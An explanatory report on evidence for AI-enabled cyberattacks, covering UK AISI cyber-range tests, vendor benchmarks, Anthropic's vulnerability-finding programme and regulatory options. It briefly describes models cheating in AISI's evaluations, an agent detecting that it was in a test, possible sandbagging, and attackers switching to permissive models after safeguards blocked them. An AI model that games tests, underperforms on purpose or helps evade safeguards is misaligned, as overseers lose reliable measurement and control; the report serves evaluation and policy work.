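# Evidence on AI-Enabled Cyberoffence and How Regulators Should Respond

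## What AI-enabled cyberoffence is and what counts as evidence of it

AI-enabled cyberoffence is the use of AI systems to break into computers, steal from them or disrupt them. An attack counts as AI-enabled if an AI system did any of the attacker's work, so the category ranges from a criminal using a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email to a program planning and carrying out a whole intrusion alone.

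Two announcements by British government bodies, a week apart, show how the evidence varies. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, warned that attackers with AI tools were getting in through old weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help, a result set out in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The findings are compatible because the NCSC described what attackers had done with the tools available to them, while AISI measured what the strongest models could do in a test.

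### How an attack unfolds

To attack an organisation, an attacker must complete a series of stages, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. Security specialists call this series a kill chain, as The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* explains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* gives a list of the stages from Google's threat analysts. The attacker first looks for a way in, which is called reconnaissance, and then gains access, secures the foothold, obtains wider permissions, explores the network and moves from machine to machine. The last stage is the objective itself, which may be to copy data, move money or shut something down.

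Attackers often first get in by ordinary means. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88% of the incidents that the NCSC recorded at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through applications open to the public internet, remote-access services, the misuse of genuine accounts, or phishing. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

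A vulnerability is a security flaw, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Someone who knows that a flaw exists may still need days of skilled work to develop an exploit. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it. Most other flaws have a fix, called a patch, and attackers rely on the victim not having installed it. Sometimes attackers need no software flaw, because they can get in with a default password that nobody changed. Malware is software written to do harm. Criminals use one kind, ransomware, to lock a victim's files and demand payment for their return.

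A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it can take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, such as running a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold. The same model can do much better with a better scaffold. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI acknowledges that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the results of its own tests.

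Attackers can download a ready-made scaffold, called an agentic offensive framework, instead of building one. These frameworks are freely available security-testing software that lets AI agents attack systems automatically. The best known is ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026. Its operator sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft's analysts found that ARTEX relies on existing testing tools and techniques and adds no new ones, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

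Developers try to prevent misuse with refusals, filters and monitoring. These safeguards are improving, but some misuse still gets past them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker refused by one model can also switch to another. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, could see into ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases exposed. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

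Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, estimates from AISI's work that these models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Help Net Security quotes him as expecting open models to match the cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027.

### Four claims that reports run together

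The claim that AI is making cyberattacks worse can mean at least four things: that a model can do some part of an attack (capability), that it helps a person do it (uplift), that attackers are using it (use), or that losses are rising because of it (harm). Each needs its own kind of evidence, but news stories and official warnings switch between them, often within a paragraph.

**Capability** is what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The evidence comes from tests with a clear end point, such as a capture-the-flag task, a short exercise in which the solver must exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token, or a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. One clean success shows that a model can do something, but a failure shows much less, since another scaffold or a bigger budget might have changed the result.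 Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI accordingly described its December findings as the models' minimum capabilities.

**Uplift** is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires a comparison, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns similar people to work with or without the AI. Attackers already had search engines, manuals and free hacking software, and if those would have achieved the same result, the uplift is zero, however impressive the model looks. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reproduces an FBI warning that ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. This is a claim of uplift, and it carries some weight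 because it comes from investigators who have seen the cases, but it is not a controlled comparison. AISI did not measure how much the models in its December test could help a human attacker.

Capability and uplift become harder to distinguish as the human contribution shrinks. In one cryptocurrency-theft campaign that Check Point examined, the operator set 292 objectives and the agents then exchanged 400,791 messages with no further prompting. If a person does little except name the target, a test of the agent alone comes close to measuring what that person can now achieve. Uplift experiments are most informative when the agent contributes but the person still has to judge, correct and choose.

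Showing **use** requires evidence from real attacks, such as server logs, seized machines, account records or the attacker's own console. This evidence is hard to get. Sophos (2026), a security company, could show AI's role in one case because the attackers had left their development framework on a device its staff could examine. It cautions that in many incidents AI help leaves no visible trace in the records, so the true share of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can document. The cases investigators do see are also a skewed sample. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which can include only people who used its service and were caught. Check Point's ten exposed installations, out of 1,608 that were live and publicly reachable, belonged to operators careless enough to expose them, and more careful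 operators may work quite differently.

Evidence of **harm** must show a loss and give a reason to think that the loss would have been smaller without AI. Heavy use of AI does not establish a loss. The cryptocurrency campaign produced 230 findings but earned its operator nothing, partly because the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. That does not rule out a loss, since the victims may still have had to pay for a clean-up. National statistics record incidents well enough, but a total cannot separate the attacks that AI made possible from those that would have happened anyway. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in its last reporting year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. That year closed on 31 August 2026, just before the rise in AI-driven attacks that the agency dates from September, according to UA.News'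 *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, so the figures that might show an effect will come a year later.

### From attacks to losses

A simple formula connects the four claims to the thing regulators care about:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The figures in the table are illustrative. Suppose that a group of organisations faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs £100,000.

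| Illustrative case | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | £100,000 | £1 million |
| Attempts triple | 3,000 | 1% | £100,000 | £3 million |
| Attempts triple, and better patching halves the success rate | 3,000 | 0.5% | £100,000 | £1.5 million |

In the last row, the defenders have done well and are still worse off than when they started. To get back to £1 million, they would have to cut the success rate to a third of its old level.

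The most direct argument that AI raises losses is that it increases the number of attempted attacks. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected AI tools to increase the volume of attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, explains why the volume might rise sharply. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning, whereas agents can examine any target closely. If Roth is right, losses may not rise in proportion to attempts, because the success rate and the average loss per success will change too. Many of the new targets will have weak defences, which raises the success rate, and many will be small organisations with less to lose, which lowers the average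 loss.

Real success rates are hard to determine, partly because there is no agreed definition of an attempt. One group that Microsoft tracked made more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in a single run against Microsoft 365. The success rate is close to zero if each sign-in counts as an attempt, but it can be substantial if each targeted organisation counts as one. According to iAfrica, the security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%. Both counts are minimums, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

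A test score is none of the three terms. It doesn't measure attempts, because no attacker took part, or losses, because the company was simulated. Confusion usually starts because the score looks like a success rate, but the success rate in the formula covers the whole attack, against real defenders, by whoever happens to be attacking. AISI's test covered only one stretch of an attack, with the safeguards off and no security team watching, and a set-up error had placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, according to AISI, a real attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, obtain first access, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

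Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 1% success rate is the product of three chances: 10% that the attacker gets in, 20% that an attacker who is in can take over the network, and 50% that this happens before the defenders react. A new model then gets a perfect score on a test of the second step, taking over the network every time. If every attacker uses it, the overall success rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the expected loss from £1 million to £5 million. If only one attempt in ten uses it, because the other attackers lack access or money or do not bother, the rate rises to 1.4% and the expected loss to £1.4 million. The perfect score matters a great deal, but how much it raises the expected loss depends on quantities that the test did not measure.

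There is no agreed way yet to make this conversion with real data. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers for *AI Security Priorities*. Its priorities for the field include building frameworks that connect AI capabilities to outcomes in cybersecurity and society.

### Two ways to regulate

Regulators therefore have to decide whether to act while the evidence is strongest on capability and weakest on harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

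One option for regulators is a capability-triggered rule, which imposes duties on an AI developer, such as stronger safeguards, once a model passes a stated capability threshold. The rule requires evidence only of capability, so it can take effect before anyone has shown uplift, use or harm.

The other answer relies on two kinds of existing obligation. Product liability makes producers legally responsible for harm from defective products, and security duties require organisations to build, run or maintain systems securely, regardless of who or what attacks them. These obligations mostly affect the success rate, and they fit Haigh's advice that the most important response is to reduce the openings available to any capable attacker, human or AI-assisted.

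## Tests of AI models in simulated attacks

Rules triggered by a model's capabilities depend on someone measuring those capabilities. For cyberattacks, testers mostly use capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, and AISI has tested successive generations of models on both.

### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag task, the flag is a hidden string of characters that the solver should be able to reach only by exploiting the planted flaw. A program checks the answer, so nobody has to judge how good an attempt was. The testers connect the model to a scaffold and give it a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They run each task several times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens.

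These tasks are easy to repeat and compare, but each one tests only one skill. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved beyond tasks adapted from public challenges because they were unrealistic and too simple, and barely represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to get past.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine the skills needed for an attack. AISI's earlier ranges were networks of simulated machines in which the builders had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain, and the attacker started with a foothold. Because the builders know the route, they can count how many steps a model completes as well as how many runs reach the end. The step count tracks progress before any model finishes, but only roughly, since a model that completes 16 of 32 steps may be well short of halfway if the later steps are harder.

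When an attack on a cyber range has many steps, a model that gets only slightly better at each step can double its completion rate. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 96.3% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish about three runs in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). If its reliability at each step rises to 98.4%, it will finish about six in ten. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step.

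### The narrow tasks and The Last Ones

In spring 2026, AISI's suite had 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which averaged 71.4% on the expert tier against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The next two models scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than four points between two AISI evaluations a few weeks apart, so the gap of under three points between the top two models does not establish which was better.

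Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of its model, and that some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on various cyber benchmarks. The near-tie shows that Anthropic's model was not unique, but it is poor evidence that either model was harmless, because both had also completed a cyber range that no earlier model had finished.

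That range is The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Until April 2026, models completed only part of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the seven AISI had tested by then. *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, a summary of that study, reports that it completed 18 steps at about £65 a run, while The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an average of 16. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

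A month later, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in AISI's first report and three of ten in the May update.

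With ten attempts per model, such comparisons are imprecise. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the old and new versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. The change from no completions by any model to repeated completions by two developers' models is much better established than the ranking among the models that succeeded.

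AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

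The ranges also separate models that perform similarly on short tasks. In a comparison that AISI published in July, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well on 70 narrow tasks as closed models from four to five months earlier. The gap was wider on the ranges, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.2 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones therefore depend on the test used.

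### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contained an attack route that its builders had planted for models to find. AISI designed Zero Energy, the range behind its announcement of 1 December, to test whether a model could find and exploit an attack path in a company network with no intentional way through. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team set out this aim in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Work on the range took five months. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture.

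The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered parts, for corporate business, systems management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which watches each machine for signs of attack. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any login. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no further guidance. They proved control by recovering the scrambled form of the password of that part's chief administrator.

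*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026; GPT-6 Astra, released in early September; and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested between 10 and 13 November.

| Model | Runs that reached the objective | Median time | Median cost | Lowest true success rate compatible with the result |
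|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines compared that time with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. AISI has not published a figure for how long a human team would need to pass it.

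Both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. It said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of the company's scale.

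#### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

Most of the limits AISI states made the models' task easier. It tested them without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had no security patches from September 2026 or later. The models also had a narrow objective, which did not require them to stay hidden, keep their access or do any damage.

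The most important problem with Zero Energy is a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services from the beginning, without first taking over the outward-facing machines as intended. In effect, they started partly inside the network. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Until then, Zero Energy is much weaker evidence of a model's ability to break in than of what it can do once inside.

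The simulated network also differed from a real company's in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. It was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. This one had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems to exploit, and the models had no internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the simulated company may have been more secure than many real ones.

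#### What twelve successes out of twelve can establish

A perfect score from twelve runs does not prove that a model always succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹². That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

so any true rate above about 78% would produce a clean sweep more than one time in twenty. This is the one-sided 95% bound in the table. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs the bound is 76%. The same reasoning applies to failure. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

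For an attacker who can try again, a 78% success rate is nearly as good as 100%. Two independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success and would cost about $340 in total, based on the median cost per attempt. On a live network, however, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and cause the second to fail.

The larger uncertainty is how often GPT-6.2 Astra would beat hardened company networks in general, and more runs on the same network would not reduce it. All twelve runs attacked Zero Energy, so the bound describes only how reliably the model beats that network. AISI has only one network and would need many different ones to estimate the general rate.

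### Tests run with developers or by them

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its tests are publicly funded, though it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Developers took part more directly in the tests behind other widely quoted results.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive abilities, evaluated GPT-6 Astra in collaboration with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does not state who paid for the evaluation. The main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware. Each has an objective that the testers can verify but no planted flaw, so some require the model to discover a zero-day.

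| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty labels did not predict the models' results well. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. The testers evidently misjudged what makes a challenge hard for a model, which matters for anyone who wants to set a threshold such as "solves hard tasks".

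GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Another was in a common web browser. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers for the test, so that flaw alone would not compromise an ordinary user's browser. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the software.

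In a separate test of multi-stage attacks, CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. The two models were already close on a set of short tasks, and Irregular found almost no progress on evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy did not test whether models could avoid detection, so the results from AISI's range are consistent with those from Irregular's short tasks. The newest models have become much better at finding a way through systems, but there is little evidence of a similar gain in avoiding detection.

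Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI calls the network that the same model took over "hardened". The word has no fixed meaning. Irregular mostly tested individual products as their makers ship them, while AISI tested a network that followed many standard defensive practices but had a configuration mistake and a disabled protection. A regulator who quotes either conclusion should say what the defenders had done.

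OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. According to the security company MindFort, the benchmark uses 20 serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, spread over 13 releases. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and the previous model scored 78.5%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

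The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible explanations. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model's training data may have included discussions of the older flaws, in which case part of the perfect score reflects memory. The lower figure matters more to an attacker, because organisations are more likely to have patched the older flaws. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days on its own during OpenAI's test on recently disclosed flaws, a result the score does not capture.

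### How fast the scores are rising

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to the news site tokenfeed. At the revised rate, task length would multiply by 5.9 in a year rather than 2.8.

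Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The Decoder reports that they had saturated AISI's test environment. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, testers can't tell how far its limit lies beyond the longest tasks, so any exact doubling time then depends on a few long tasks and on extrapolation. AISI said only that task length doubles "on the order of months, not years", and added that it could not tell from its evidence how the rate would change or how models would perform against defended company systems.

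The estimates have two further weaknesses. First, AISI's figures for expert time are inconsistent. It puts The Last Ones at 20 hours, but the summary of its earlier study of Opus 4.6 gives 14 hours for the same 32-step attack. The choice between them shifts a model's measured task length by half a doubling, or more than two months of apparent progress at the 4.7-month doubling time. Second, AISI found that raising the cap on computing changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier appears to move.

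Results on Zero Energy give a more concrete but narrower indication. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks apart, both solved the range, and the newer model's median cost was 61% lower and its median time 64% lower. This covers only two models on one network, and both benefited from the same set-up error. But the comparison is like-for-like, unlike one between results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but that it cannot quantify the difference.

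### How much of a score belongs to the model

In each of these tests, the score measures the model and its scaffold together, so a high score does not by itself show that the model is powerful. For example, a team might build a pipeline of handcrafted components around a language model small enough to run on a laptop. If the pipeline found all ten flaws planted in a test and the model alone found two, the other eight finds would depend on the components.

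The example is invented, and it suits handcrafted components because people who know what kinds of flaw to expect can build that knowledge into the pipeline. Finding a planted flaw is also a smaller task than taking over a network. Still, the example shows why a report that "an AI system found every vulnerability" is weak evidence of a powerful model unless the testers also report what the system could do with a different model, or what the model could do without the system.

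This most weakens comparisons between results from different scaffolds, such as one company's product against another company's bare model. It matters much less where testers change only the model. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra and Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber, and AISI tested its three OpenAI models on the same range. If each also kept the scaffold and budget the same, the gap between Sol's failures and the Astra models' successes comes from the models. In Zero Energy, the models also built many of their own tools, so handcrafted components can explain less of their performance.

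If a skilled team could get strong results from a tiny model, regulators who set a threshold only for the model's ability would miss some dangerous systems. Those systems would be cheap to run and, if the model were open-weight, impossible to withdraw.

Scores can also mislead when a model reaches the flag without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is hard to define in these tests because the skill being tested is getting round a system's intended limits. Two of the models in Zero Energy took over a network that was more open than its builders intended. AISI counted those runs as successes and disclosed the error. This seems right, because real networks also contain configuration mistakes and readers need to know which stage of the attack this one removed.

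### Why the tests may understate ability

Other evidence suggests that the scores are too low. Engadget quotes AISI's belief that the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has published. One reason is that test budgets are limited. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as its token budget rose, up to the limit of 100 million. In a joint study with Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. A criminal group or state that expects a large return can spend more than a tester. Each run of Opus 4.6 cost £65, far less than a successful intrusion could bring in.

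A better scaffold can also raise the score, as AISI acknowledges of its own tests, so a result may understate what a determined team could achieve with the same model. Nobody has measured this gap for the Astra models.

Saturated tests also hide progress. A score of 100% on ExploitBench doesn't show whether a model can only just complete the benchmark or could solve much harder tasks. CyBench, another widely used set of tasks, is saturated too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in it.

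Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test might score higher because it attacks more freely when nothing real is at stake, or lower because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but that work does not show that any model in its cyber tests held back.

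The institute's forecasts have been too low. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one released in September did. It has repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. So far it has run only OpenAI's models on the range, so nobody knows how well the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or the Chinese developers would do there.

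## Experiments on real software and with human participants

A cyber range contains only the vulnerabilities its builders put there, deliberately or by mistake. Researchers have also tested AI models on software that millions of people already use, where nobody knows beforehand what vulnerabilities exist. Others have run experiments in which people attempt attacks with and without AI help.

### Flaws in software already in use

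The US defence research agency DARPA ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws in a simulated environment, and seven finalist teams entered automated systems to find and repair them. The systems found 54 of the flaws (77%, up from 37% in the previous year's semi-final) and patched 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each completed task cost $152.

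Those totals combine the results of seven teams, so they may overstate what any one system could do. The winning team also relied mostly on conventional testing methods and used language models alongside them.

AI agents had found few flaws in real software by summer 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that a language-model agent found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, that Berkeley researchers found 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and that Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 that summer. The Forum argued from this history that the newest models were following a trend and should have surprised nobody. That argument is easier to accept for benchmark scores than for the number of flaws found, which soon rose from dozens to thousands. Some of that rise must reflect how much companies now spend on searching.

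The jump came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic's researchers warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed.

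Mythos Preview was also much better than Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched, and the model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

A zero-day is better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. The doubt about whether OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench reflects memorisation therefore mostly doesn't apply to zero-days.

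### How many findings were real, and how many were fixed

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations that build or maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. It also scanned open-source software itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

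Outsiders can check the open-source figures more easily. By May the model had reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them.

The 62.4% is well below the agreement Anthropic reported in April, when its contractors matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of 198 reports. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the May figure also counts false reports as disagreements, but even among the valid reports only 69% kept their rating. The April sample evidently overstated how reliable the model's ratings were. Anthropic's headline claim still holds, since 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

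The repairs lagged far behind. The table gives the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November, covering all its models and all severity levels.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
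| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, often as volunteers, had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may need no patch, because Anthropic's unreviewed reports could include false ones. The outside firms had checked only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic says human review limits the rate.

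*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called these numbers "fishy", with almost nothing patched and the details withheld, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has partly answered such doubts with a public ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had written the finding down by a certain date, but not that the finding was serious.

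Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made a more detailed challenge in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year, and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. He also counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, about a third of the 629 shown as fixed on its dashboard. Neither count explains the gap, but on either one, fewer than one in eight reported flaws had a fix.

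That only two flaws were exploited is weak evidence about danger. Project Glasswing exists so that defenders reach flaws before attackers do. The low count could mean that the project succeeded or that the flaws were trivial.

Garrity's doubts about Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate are stronger. He asks how the rate could have risen while the ledger gained more than 1,600 duplicates. This was possible because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The rate therefore measures how often the model identifies a real bug, not the share of findings that make software safer.

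### OpenAI's zero-days and the British government's trials

OpenAI has published much less data. During the company's benchmark of recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days and used them in a working attack. OpenAI says it is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. In separate assessments led by experts, the model took control of a computer through a hardened browser, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts or say how much the experts contributed. It ran the benchmark with the access it gives to approved defenders, not the model's ordinary public settings.

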